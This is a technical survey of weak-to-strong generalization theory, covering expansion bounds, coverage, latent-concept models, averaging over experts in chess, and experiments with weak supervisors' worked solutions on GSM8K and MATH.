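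The calculation sets ρ to 0 instead of measuring it. This matters little for negative reviews, because the bound would stay below 0.11 unless the student failed to be robust on about a quarter of the inputs. A more serious weakness is that five students may not include the one with the worst expansion. The researchers also used a classifier trained on correct labels to discard paraphrases whose sentiment had changed, which requires such labels.

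The student also did well on uncovered reviews, with errors of 0.16 and 0.29, below their bounds of 0.37 and 0.33. A student that only counted words, trained on the same pseudolabels, couldn't benefit from neighbours because its representation didn't bring them together. It copied the supervisor on covered reviews and called every uncovered review negative. Its overall accuracy was 50.1%, compared with 81.8% for the SentenceBERT student.

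### One label per problem, and a supervisor that is usually right

Applying the theory to mathematics requires a single label for each problem. The final answer can be the label, but a worked solution can't. The roommates problem then has the label 25 and belongs to the same class as every other problem whose answer is 25. The theorem allows any finite number of classes but makes assumptions about each one separately. If the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K were grouped by answer, most classes would have too few problems to estimate an error rate, let alone expansion.

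Many supervisors in reasoning experiments also fail the requirement that α be below one half. The Gemma-2b supervisor of Yang and colleagues, for example, was wrong on about three quarters of the GSM8K test problems. When α is above one half, the factor 2α/(1 − 2α) is negative and the bound is meaningless. The limit is natural with two classes, where a supervisor that is wrong more than half the time gives the wrong label more often than the right one. With many possible answers, such a supervisor can still give the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

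Suppose two supervisors answer the roommates problem many times, and each is right 40% of the time. One gives twelve different wrong answers, each 5% of the time. The other gives the same wrong answer, 15, the remaining 60% of the time.

| | Scattered errors | One repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer (25) | 40% | 40% |
| Most common wrong answer | 5% | 60% |
| Most common answer overall | 25, right | 15, wrong |

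A student that learns its supervisor's most common answer will always be right in one case and always wrong in the other, while a student that reproduces all the answers in proportion will be right 40% of the time in both. With two classes, a supervisor that is right 40% of the time must give the wrong label the other 60% of the time, so this difference between the cases can't arise.

So the supervisor's accuracy is not enough to predict what a student can learn from it. A better quantity is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong one, which is 0.35 for the scattered supervisor and −0.20 for the other. Researchers can estimate it by sampling repeatedly on problems with known answers. (Counting answers still ignores whatever a student might learn from a wrong solution whose steps are mostly sound.)

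Real models show both patterns. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 34-billion-parameter model on the easier problems of a competition dataset and tested it on 500 problems of mixed difficulty. It solved 24.8% when it wrote one solution by always choosing the most likely next token, and 46.0% when the researchers took the most common of 256 sampled answers. On many problems, its errors were scattered enough for the right answer to be the most common. On the other 54%, the most common answer was still wrong after 256 samples, and more sampling would probably not have helped much.

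### Paraphrases and changed numbers

The remaining requirement is that neighbours share a label, and the two obvious ways to alter a mathematics problem both cause trouble.

A paraphrase keeps the correct answer, but it probably keeps the supervisor's error too. If a weak model leaves out the doubling because it can't handle "five more than twice as many", it will likely leave it out again when Bob is renamed Robert. If no paraphrase turns a wrong answer into a right one, *c* is 0 and only the uninformative bound remains. The film reviews were an unusually favourable case, because the supervisor's label depended on a single word and the researchers replaced exactly that word. Lang and colleagues ran no test on mathematics. A simple one would be to reword each problem several times and count how often the supervisor switches between right and wrong.

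Changing a number does the opposite. A weak model may well get the calculation right with some numbers and wrong with others, so neighbouring problems could have right and wrong pseudolabels. But changing the number also changes the answer, which is 25 with 10 roommates and 29 with 12. A student that solves both problems gives them different labels, so it is not robust by the theory's definition. Some experiments on preference data use embedding distance to find neighbours, but this doesn't avoid the difficulty, since two problems that differ in one number are likely to have similar embeddings.

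### Judging solutions instead of writing them

One way to avoid this difficulty is to switch to the verification task, where the input includes a finished solution and the only two classes are correct and incorrect. Neighbours can then differ in their numbers too. For example, replacing 10 with 12 throughout turns the correct solution 2 × 10 + 5 = 25 into 2 × 12 + 5 = 29, which is still correct, and the incorrect solution 10 + 5 = 15 into 12 + 5 = 17, which is still incorrect.

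The error condition still applies to each class separately, and a lenient supervisor can fail it. For example, a supervisor that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 60% of incorrect ones is right on 67.5% of a balanced set, but its error rate α on the incorrect class is 0.6.

The resulting theorem bounds a verifier's error over a fixed collection of solutions. If a generator writes solutions and the verifier selects among them, the result also depends on how often the generator is right, which the theorem doesn't cover. For example, if the verifier judges 95% of both correct and incorrect solutions correctly, and the generator is right one time in ten, then out of 1,000 solutions the verifier accepts 95 correct and 45 incorrect ones, so 68% of the accepted solutions are correct. On harder problems, where the generator is right one time in a hundred, a verifier with the same 5% error rate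 accepts about 10 correct and 50 incorrect solutions, so only 16% of the accepted solutions are correct. Training the generator to write what the verifier accepts would change the collection of solutions again, and the theorem doesn't cover that either.

### Neighbours that share a method

Another option is to keep the student as a generator and call two problems neighbours if the same method solves both. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) comes close to formalizing this. It uses controlled problems with a known *computation graph*, which records the operations that lead to the answer. A model generalizes "contextually" if its performance stays stable when the story around the problem changes but the graph doesn't. The paper treats this separately from extrapolation to problems that need more operations. Contextual stability resembles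 robustness in the theory of Lang and colleagues, but the paper studies stages of training and isn't designed to test expansion.

Neighbours with different numbers can share a label only if the label is the method rather than the answer. The roommates problem would have the label "double it and add five", and the weak model's pseudolabel would be "add five". Researchers would have to identify the method from a written solution and decide how to label problems that several methods solve. Ordinary competition problems also lack a computation graph.

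Even then, expansion would require the supervisor to get some problems in each group right. A weak model that always misinterprets "twice as many" gets every problem of this kind wrong, so none of them has a correctly labelled neighbour. If the model fails only on unfamiliar stories or large numbers, the same group would contain both correct and incorrect pseudolabels. Researchers could find out which case is typical by generating many synthetic versions of each problem and looking at how the supervisor's errors are distributed.

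### Easy problems as the labelled set

Coverage expansion is easier to test on mathematics. A supervisor that answers only the problems it can solve leaves the harder ones uncovered, so one can train a student on easy problems and test it on hard ones. Because these experiments normally use correct solutions for the easy problems, they test only whether the student's learning extends to problems without labels, not whether it corrects errors.

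In this case, if all the labels are correct and the student is robust, the theory bounds the student's error on uncovered inputs by the larger of *d*/*c* and *q*, where *c* now measures how well sets of hard problems connect to easy ones. But a hard problem with an easy paraphrase would hardly count as hard, so paraphrase neighbours probably could not give a useful *c*. The experiments test whether the predicted effect occurs, but they don't test the theory's explanation for it.

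Sun and colleagues used MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They fine-tuned Llemma models on solutions to problems from either all levels or only levels 1–3. Llemma models are pretrained for mathematics and are modest by present standards. The solutions came from PRM800K and MetaMath, two collections generated by other language models. The table gives the percentage of 500 test problems, drawn from all levels, that the models solved with one answer per problem.

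| Model size and solutions | Trained on levels 1–5 | Trained on levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, PRM800K | 20.6 | 19.8 |
| 34 billion, PRM800K | 25.6 | 24.8 |
| 7 billion, MetaMath | 31.4 | 30.0 |
| 34 billion, MetaMath | 35.4 | 32.2 |

Leaving out the hard problems lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 3.2 points. This small drop is weaker evidence of coverage expansion than it appears, at least for the smaller model with MetaMath solutions. On levels 4–5, that model solved 14.9% of problems when trained only on easy problems and 13.7% when trained on everything, a difference of about three problems. Training on hard solutions barely helped with hard problems, so there was little improvement for training on easy problems to match. The full training set helped mainly on levels 1–3, where it raised accuracy from 44.1% to 51.7%.

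Sun and colleagues mainly claim that evaluators generalize to hard problems better than generators do. They trained reward models on solutions to easy problems, partly with a label for each step, and used the scores to weight the votes among sampled answers. This weighted voting beat plain majority voting, by a larger margin on the hard problems. The reason may be that easy and hard problems are more alike in their individual solution steps than as whole problems. If so, a verifier that judges single steps has closer neighbours to learn from.

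Using the evaluator to train the generator helped less on hard problems. With PRM800K solutions, reinforcement learning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 28.2% to 45.4% on levels 1–3, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on levels 4–5. The training had included hard questions, with the evaluator scoring the answers.

Other results disagree about how far easy data can reach. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy data recovered 70–100% of the gain from training on hard data. They also warned that the share may fall when the gap in difficulty is large enough. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a finer measure of difficulty. They collected the results of thousands of language models on six datasets, including GSM8K and MATH, and fitted a model from educational testing:

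$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Here θ is a language model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal bins by β, fine-tuned seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one bin at a time, and tested them on the others. Transfer was best between adjacent bins and weakened as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On GSM8K, Qwen models showed moderate transfer across bins, but Llama models showed none for most bins.

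Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they relied on human ideas of difficulty and divided problems into two or three broad groups. Their data partly support this. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH. A set of problems that is "hard" by human standards may therefore contain many that are easy for models.

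However, the two findings don't directly contradict each other, because they use different scores. Hase and colleagues divide the gain from easy data by the gain from hard data, so a small gain can still be a large share. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the untrained model and leave out training and testing on the same bin, so one can't calculate the share that easy data recovered. Their bins are also small, with about 130 problems each for GSM8K and MATH. The models had already been instruction-tuned, so five passes over so few examples may have improved them little.

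None of these experiments measured expansion. Transfer should fade with distance if generalising to uncovered problems depends on their having covered neighbours, but almost any account of learning predicts the same.

### The other meaning of coverage

Recent theory about training language models uses "coverage" for something else: how much probability a generator gives to good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a *coverage profile* that compares a model $\hat\pi$ with a source π of responses:

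$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\right].$$

The coverage profile at *N* is the probability that a response drawn from the source is at least *N* times less likely under the model than under the source. A lower value means better coverage. Suppose the source writes each of two correct solutions half the time, and the model writes them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.001. The source is then 5 times as likely as the model to write the first solution and 500 times as likely to write the second, so the profile is 0.5 at *N* = 100 and 0 at *N* = 1,000. Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the profile determines how well one can do by drawing about *N* responses and keeping the one with the highest reward.

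Either kind of coverage can occur without the other. A supervisor may answer every problem, which covers all the inputs, but never write a correct solution. Or it may label only 6% of the problems while the student already solves the rest one time in ten.

Coverage of good responses has an advantage over misfit for long texts. KL divergence gives a bound on the profile,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\ln(N/e)},$$

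but it is often useless in practice. Even for a 200-token solution with a divergence of only 2 nats, one would need an *N* of about 1.3 billion to guarantee a profile of 0.1 or less. In a graph reasoning task, Chen and colleagues found that the divergence after training grew in proportion to the length of the text, while the profile did not grow with length. Their main theorems explain why next-token prediction can behave this way, though they assume realizability.

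Good coverage in this sense is useful only if something can pick out the good responses. The two supervisors that are right 40% of the time cover the answer 25 equally well, and five samples from either have a 92% chance of containing it. They would be equally useful with a perfect checker, but if the answer were chosen by majority vote, the supervisor that repeats its mistake would usually lead to the wrong one.

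## Assumptions written for generators: latent concepts and averaging over experts

The misfit and expansion theorems were first developed for models that predict numbers or classes, and most of the difficulty came from extending them to text. Two other theories assume from the start that models draw their outputs from a probability distribution, as language models do. In one, a language model is a mixture of hidden concepts, and training it on weak supervision generally fails. In the other, many imperfect experts produce the training data, and the question is when a model that imitates them all can outperform the best of them.

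### A model as a mixture of concepts

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a strong model has several hidden ways of responding, called *latent concepts*, such as personas or methods of solving a problem. The model picks a concept for each prompt and responds accordingly. The theory also assumes that alignment teaches the model no new concepts and only changes how often it uses each one.

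Their main example is a pirate persona. The researchers told Falcon-7B, a small model, to answer as a pirate and asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*. It answered in a pirate's voice but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The weak model thus has the desired concept but poor knowledge, while the strong model has the knowledge but doesn't normally talk like a pirate. The aim is a strong model that gives correct answers as a pirate.

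A follow-up, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, states the assumptions more generally. Let *x* be a prompt, *y* a response and *k* a concept. The strong model before training (*p*) and after ideal alignment (*q*) is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_k p(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k), \qquad q(y\mid x)=\sum_k q(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k).$$

The two differ only in the proportions of the concepts, a change called *latent concept shift*. The weak supervisor uses the concepts in the wanted proportions but has its own, biased version *w* of each:

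$$q(y'\mid x)=\sum_k q(k\mid x)\,w(y'\mid x,k).$$

The learner can sample from the untrained strong model and from the supervisor. It never observes the concepts or any responses from the ideally aligned model.

This is a strong assumption for mathematics. If the concepts are methods of solving problems, training can make the student use a good method more often but can't make it better at that method. Even the ideal target fails on a problem that none of the student's methods solves. Researchers can check part of this assumption by sampling many solutions from the untrained student and looking for correct ones, which measures its coverage of good responses. However, finding a correct solution doesn't show that it came from a separate concept.

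For sequences of tokens, both papers use a hidden Markov model, which writes text by moving between hidden states *h* and emitting a token *o* from each:

$$h_t \sim \theta_k(\cdot\mid h_{t-1}), \qquad o_t \sim \tau(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

The concept determines θ, the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The weak supervisor has the same θ as the strong model for each concept, but different emission probabilities τ.

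In a worked solution, the states might be steps such as "multiply", "add" and "give the answer". A weak model that writes 2 × 10 = 30 takes the right step but emits a wrong token, which the assumption allows. The weak model in the roommates problem left out the doubling, so it moved to the wrong state, which the assumption excludes. Treating "add five without doubling" as a separate concept doesn't help, because the supervisor would then have the wrong proportions of concepts, which the theory also excludes. The hidden Markov version therefore fits arithmetic slips better than misread problems.

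### Why weak training misses the target

Somerstep and colleagues require a successful method to converge to the target as the amount of data grows. They prove that weak training fails this test in regression. Their version of weak training fits the supervisor's outputs while also staying close to the strong model's original outputs, since fine-tuning is usually short and changes the model only partly. If the original outputs have weight η, a flexible enough student ends up at a weighted average of the two sources. Its squared error is

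$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta\, b_P + (1-\eta)\, b_W)^2\big],$$

where $b_P$ is the bias of the untrained strong model and $b_W$ that of the supervisor. (The published bound has slightly different coefficients.)

Suppose the target output is 10, the untrained strong model averages 16 and the supervisor averages 13. Every weighted average of the two models lies between 13 and 16, however much data there is. If the supervisor averaged 7 instead, giving the strong model a weight of one third would produce 10, but finding that weight would require correct labels. The earlier paper rules out such lucky cancellation by assuming that the concepts are orthogonal to each other and that the supervisor's bias doesn't point towards any of the unwanted ones.

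The intuition is said to carry over to sequences, but no corresponding proof is given. The remark is plausible, since a student that can reproduce the supervisor's distribution of texts will reproduce the supervisor's wrong tokens if it sees enough of them.

This is consistent with the misfit theorem, which guarantees a gain from weak training only if the student cannot copy all of the supervisor's errors. In the earlier two-input example, the student gained because it could not copy the supervisor's error on the second input. In the regression model of Somerstep and colleagues, the student can learn any linear function, including the supervisor's, so it can copy every error and the theorem does not guarantee a gain.

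The two theories use the same geometry. Somerstep and colleagues show that one could improve the weak labels by replacing them with the closest mixture of the strong model's own concepts, which is again a projection onto a convex set that contains the target. The theories differ on whether ordinary training on the weak labels performs that projection.

The type of supervisor error also matters. The expansion theory of Lang and colleagues requires wrongly labelled inputs to have correctly labelled neighbours, but there may be none if the supervisor is biased everywhere within a concept. If the supervisor's errors are instead random noise that averages to zero, weak training in the earlier regression model converges to the target, provided it isn't also pulled back towards the untrained strong model. It needs more data than training on correct labels. The negative result therefore depends on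 bias that the student can learn, which researchers can test for by checking whether the student repeats the supervisor's errors on new problems.

### Refining the labels first

Both papers also study *label refinement*, in which the strong model rewrites the weak labels before training on them. In the main version, the prompt contains a few questions with the supervisor's answers, followed by a new question. The strong model infers the concept from the examples and answers the new question itself. In the Billy the Kid example, GPT-3.5 kept the pirate voice but named Paul Newman. Yang and colleagues developed a similar method for mathematics.

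The refined labels have the distribution

$$q_{\text{re}}(y\mid x)=\sum_k \hat q(k\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,k),$$

where $\hat q(k\mid x)$ is how often the strong model infers concept *k* from the weak examples. Each response uses the strong model's own version of a concept, so the supervisor's factual errors don't enter directly. But the strong model may infer the wrong concept.

Suppose the strong model has two concepts, plain and pirate, and starts with a 10% probability for pirate. Each weak example is three times as likely under the pirate concept as under the plain one. Five examples change the odds for pirate from 1:9 to 27:1, so about 96% of the refined labels are in the pirate voice. The other 4% are plain, and that share stays the same however many questions are refined with five examples each. Somerstep and colleagues call this an *irreducible error*.

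The earlier paper has a more favourable theorem, which bounds the student's error, up to constant factors, by

$$\frac{d\sigma^2}{n_{\text{re}}}+\sum_{k\ne k^*}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\,e^{-\rho\, n}.$$

Here *d* is the number of input dimensions, σ² is the noise, $n_{\text{re}}$ is the number of refined labels, and *n* is the number of examples in the prompt. The α are the original proportions of the concepts, and *k*\* is the wanted concept. The rate ρ is lower for weaker supervisors. Both terms shrink to zero as $n_{\text{re}}$ and *n* grow. In the pirate case, ten examples would give odds of 6,561:1. The error is therefore irreducible only if the number of examples in the prompt stays fixed or the examples point to the wrong concept.

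The second problem is harder to fix. If the supervisor's pirate answers were so odd that each was only two thirds as likely under the strong model's pirate concept as under its plain one, five examples would lower the probability of pirate from 10% to 1.4%, and more examples would lower it further. The earlier theorem excludes this by assumption. For hidden Markov models, Somerstep and colleagues give a condition under which the strong model's inference becomes reliable as *n* grows. Write $W_k$ for the supervisor's text under concept *k* and $P_k$ for the strong model's. For every other concept *k*, the condition requires

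$$\mathrm{KL}(W_{k^*}\,\|\,W_k) > \mathrm{KL}(W_{k^*}\,\|\,P_{k^*}) + \epsilon_k,$$

where $\epsilon_k$ accounts for the separators between examples. In other words, the supervisor's text in the wanted concept must differ more from its text in other concepts than from the strong model's text in the wanted one. The result also needs several technical assumptions.

In one of their experiments, the strong model seems to have made a wrong inference. The researchers wanted a model that represents women well in stories about male-dominated jobs. As weak labels, they used short biographies of famous women that contained deliberate factual errors. When they asked the strong model to infer the values behind these labels, it picked up harmful ones, because the biographies misdescribed the women's achievements. Asking it only to improve each biography worked better. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.76 out of 10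 for accuracy before training, 6.81 after training on the flawed biographies and 8.77 after training on the improved ones.

### A procedure that identifies the concepts

To show that the remaining error is avoidable, Somerstep and colleagues describe an idealized procedure that converges. It estimates the concepts in the strong model's outputs and, separately, the concepts and their proportions in the supervisor's outputs. It then matches the two sets of concepts and combines the strong model's version of each concept with the supervisor's proportions.

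This works only if different sets of concepts can't produce the same overall distribution, and if the supervisor's version of each concept is closer to its proper match than to any other. For hidden Markov models, the proof also requires each hidden state to have an *anchor word*, a token that no other state can emit. In a worked solution, one token would have to appear only in multiplication steps, another only in addition steps, and so on. Ordinary mathematical writing probably has few such tokens. The researchers say the procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

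### The tests on word problems and personas

For the GSM8K word problems, the weak supervisors were Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B and a small Gemma model, each first fine-tuned on good solutions. The student was GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model. Somerstep and colleagues trained it on the weak solutions, on refined solutions, or on solutions by GPT-4o, the stronger "oracle" model. GPT-4o also graded the results, checking both the reasoning and the final answer. Training on the weak solutions taught the student no mathematical reasoning. Training on refined solutions worked better, but not as well as training on GPT-4o's.

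The earlier paper also compared the trained students with their untrained versions, and Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats that baseline. Training on weak supervision often left GPT-3.5-Turbo well below its baseline on both GSM8K and the harder MATH problems. Training on refined solutions raised it above the baseline, but GPT-4o-mini gained little.

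These results fit the theory but don't test its main assumption, because nobody identified any concepts in the solutions or ran the idealized procedure on them. The gap between refinement and the oracle doesn't measure the irreducible error either, because the ideal student in the theory uses its own version of each concept, whereas GPT-4o's solutions might also teach the student mathematics it didn't know.

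The persona experiments are closer to the theory. In the earlier paper, the researchers told four weak models to talk like pirates and had them answer the first 100 questions of Dolly, a dataset of general instructions. The strong models were not given this instruction and had to learn the persona from the answers. GPT-4o then scored the strong models' replies to 100 questions from each of two benchmarks, giving separate scores from 1 to 10 for content and pirate style. The table shows scores for GPT-4o-mini, averaged over the four weak supervisors.

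| Training method | TruthfulQA: content | TruthfulQA: style | AlpacaEval: content | AlpacaEval: style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refined labels | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Weak labels, through an intermediate model | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak answer and the student's own answer for each question | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Training through an intermediate model transferred the style along with many of the errors. Pairing each weak answer with one of the student's own, a substitute for the auxiliary confidence loss, protected the content but lost most of the style, as one would expect if training averages its two sources. Refinement kept both content and style fairly high, but the result depended on the supervisor. With Falcon, the style score on AlpacaEval was only 4.1.

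The later paper repeated the Dolly experiment with GPT-4o-mini and added an approximation of the idealized procedure. For this approximation, Somerstep and colleagues grouped the strong model's responses by similarity, found the group closest to the weak answers and fine-tuned the model on that group. Training on the weak answers lowered the content scores. Refinement preserved content but only partly transferred the persona. The grouping method did well on both content and persona.

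This experiment shows that the procedure can work when its assumptions hold, but the researchers largely ensured that they did. They instructed the weak models to use the persona and assumed that the strong model's responses were a mixture of a wanted and an unwanted persona. The method could find pirate answers only if the sampled responses included them, and GPT-4o-mini rarely talks like a pirate unprompted. Pirate answers are also easy to separate from plain ones by their vocabulary. But a correct and an incorrect solution to a word problem may differ in a single number, so grouping by similarity would probably sort them by topic or wording instead. The finding that weak training transferred factual errors is more informative, because the researchers didn't add those errors themselves.

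### Averaging over many experts

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, study a model that imitates *k* experts, each of whom supplies an equal share of the outputs for every input. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of their distributions. Its expected score *R* is then the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best expert:

$$R(\bar f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le\max_i R(f_i).$$

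This changes when one samples from the model at a low *temperature*, a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest outputs. Near zero, the model always picks the likeliest one. Suppose two chess players choose among three moves with these probabilities:

| | Mistake A | Good move | Mistake B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Player 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

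Each player finds the good move 40% of the time, and so does a model that reproduces the average. At a temperature near zero, the model always plays the good move. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model beats the best expert at a low enough temperature if and only if it also does so when it always chooses its most likely output. This requires the right output to be more likely than any single wrong one on enough inputs. The condition is similar to the one for the supervisor whose wrong answers were scattered, but here the probabilities are averages over the experts.

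A single expert can also satisfy this condition if it usually knows the right answer but sometimes picks an output at random. But if the expert is a weak model, researchers can remove the same random errors by lowering its temperature, so a student that beats it only when it samples at a high temperature provides no more than that simpler change would. Lowering the temperature wouldn't help either player in the chess example, because each player's most likely move is a mistake. Improving on them requires supervisors that make different mistakes. Most weak-to-strong experiments use only one supervisor, often with its single most likely answer as the label, so there are no differing errors on the same input to average out.

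### Where it worked in chess, and where it failed

Zhang and colleagues tested this with models of 50 million parameters, trained on the text of human games from the website Lichess. The text included the moves and results but no board, rules or player ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. They measured each model's strength in 300 games against Stockfish, a chess engine, at three difficulty levels.

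At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the probability of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the theory if weaker players make reasonable moves most of the time and blunder in different ways at critical moments.

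The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. The proposed explanation is that these players' moves vary less than those of lower-rated players. In common positions, the entropy of the players' moves, a measure of how spread out they are, was highest in the data capped at a rating of 1000 and lowest in the data capped at 1500.

That is weak evidence, since it rests on three datasets and leaves out most middlegame positions, which are too rare to measure. Entropy also counts variety among good moves, while the theory concerns wrong moves. Two models with quite different training data reached about the same strength, so a rating near 1500 may be the limit for small models that play from text alone. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

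The argument also has a problem with longer texts, because the most likely text may not contain the most likely answer. Suppose a supervisor writes the right answer in seven wordings with probability 0.1 each, and a wrong answer in one wording with probability 0.3. It is right 70% of the time, but its most likely text is wrong. Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't reliably solve this, because it doesn't add up each answer's probability across wordings. Where answers can be checked, majority voting over sampled solutions avoids the problem.

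Zhang and colleagues also lowered the temperature of several pretrained language models on reading-comprehension questions, which improved the models' scores. They didn't compare the models with the people who wrote the training texts, so the higher scores don't show that any model surpassed its sources. They stress that averaging removes errors and isn't evidence of new reasoning.

### Experts who know different things

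*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper, notes that non-experts often share misconceptions, so their errors are rarely independent. It distinguishes the averaging described above from two other ways a model can surpass its sources.

The researchers trained models on short texts about invented people and places, written by simulated experts with different false beliefs. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and erred independently on the rest, a GPT-2 model sampled at temperature 0 completed over 80% of the facts correctly. At temperature 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

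Shared errors do less harm if experts write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 10% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Each scores 50% on an even mix of questions. If each also writes 90% of the texts in their own field, a model that simply imitates the texts is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, even without a low temperature. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that such a gain requires

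$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0,$$

where *r* is an expert's score on an input and *g* the share of the texts about that input that the expert wrote. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since it also holds when one expert is better at everything and writes more. In the experiments, models reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own subjects. A comparable weak-to-strong experiment would need several supervisors that each abstain on problems they can't solve.

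In the remaining case, no expert can answer the question alone, because one knows the first of two linked facts and another knows the second. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it answered over 60% correctly, because at least one expert knew each step. Worked solutions might allow a similar gain if supervisors get different steps right. But the experts in this experiment wrote no false facts, so the experiment doesn't show that a student can assemble a correct solution from flawed ones.

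## Worked solutions as labels: mathematical reasoning

In a 2024 experiment, a student model trained on a weaker model's worked solutions did far worse than it already could with a few examples in its prompt. Another student, in 2025, gained 11 percentage points on competition problems after training on solutions from a model less than a quarter of its size. The two experiments agree more than these results suggest, but to compare them we have to be careful about what counts as a wrong label.

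### When is a solution wrong?

A class label is right or wrong as a whole. A worked solution has a final answer and a series of steps, and either can be right without the other. Take three solutions to the roommates problem, where the answer is 25:

| Solution | Final answer | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10 = 20, 20 + 5 = 25 | right | both right |
| 2 × 10 = 30, 30 − 5 = 25 | right | both wrong |
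| 2 × 10 = 20, 20 + 5 = 24 | wrong | first right, second wrong |

If only answers count, one of the three labels is wrong. If a single faulty step makes a whole solution wrong, two are wrong. If each step is graded separately, three of the six steps are wrong. A grader that looks for the words "The answer is" would reject all three solutions because of their format.

The supervisor's error rate, the α of expansion theory, therefore depends on whether an error means a wrong answer or any faulty step, and the difference can be large. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o check the steps in a sample of the solutions they selected for training. With Llama2-7b as the supervisor on GSM8K, 89.8% of the selected solutions had the right answer, but only 72.5% were free of faulty steps.

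A solution can also be mostly correct and still have a wrong answer. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* gives an example that reduces to finding the last digit of $2^{10} + 3^{10} + \dots + 11^{10}$. The supervisor set up this sum correctly but took the last digit of $5^{10}$ to be 0 instead of 5, so it answered 0 instead of 5. Judged by its answer, this solution is a wrong label. However, fine-tuning on a solution makes all of its tokens more probable, including the correct setup. The untrained student had set the problem up wrongly, but it solved the problem after training on this supervisor's solutions. This is a single chosen case, but it shows that a theory that treats the final answer as the whole label leaves out correct steps that the student is also trained on.

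### Training on everything the supervisor wrote

Yang and colleagues split the training problems into halves, as is standard, with 7,000 problems in each half for GSM8K (after adding similar problems) and 6,000 for MATH. They tried three supervisors, each with Llama2-70b as the student. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at each stage. Figures with an asterisk are not printed in the paper but follow from its PGR values.

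| | GSM8K: Gemma-2b | GSM8K: Llama2-7b | GSM8K: Mistral-7b | MATH: Gemma-2b | MATH: Llama2-7b | MATH: Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 25.2 | 33.8 | 59.5 | 11.6 | 4.4* | 13.6* |
| Student, all weak solutions | 29.0 | 42.4 | 61.3 | 10.0 | 5.8* | 14.4 |
| Student, selected solutions | 56.0 | 62.6 | 68.4 | 14.2 | 14.0 | 14.8 |
| Student, after preference training | 63.9 | 68.2 | 72.2 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
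| Strong ceiling | 72.0* | 72.0* | 72.0* | 17.8* | 17.8* | 17.8* |

Weak training on all solutions helped little. On MATH, Gemma's student did worse than Gemma, with a PGR of −0.26. Llama2-7b's student beat its supervisor but scored slightly below the untrained student, which solved 6.4% of the problems when given only the question and 7.2% when told to think step by step. The MATH test has 500 problems, so one percentage point is five problems. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which of the two MATH scores after selection, 14.2 and 14.8, is Gemma's and which is Mistral's.

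### Selecting solutions by agreement

To remove bad labels without an answer key, Yang and colleagues had the student solve each training problem too, with four of the supervisor's solutions as examples in its prompt. They kept a problem only if the two final answers agreed. With Gemma as the supervisor on GSM8K, 88% of the answers they kept were right, although Gemma solved only a quarter of the test problems. This is expected if errors are scattered, because two models then rarely reach the same wrong number. On MATH, again with Gemma as the supervisor, the filter kept only 448 of the 6,000 problems. The researchers added randomly chosen solutions on which the models disagreed to bring the set up to 1,000, and the share of right answers fell to about 30%.

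Each problem they kept comes with two solutions, one from each model, and the researchers trained separate students on each kind. They also trained students on all solutions and, for analysis only, on those whose answers were truly right. These are the GSM8K scores from the first round with Gemma:

| Training solutions | Written by Gemma | Written by the student |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.0 | 58.6 |
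| Answers agree | 42.9 | 59.2 |
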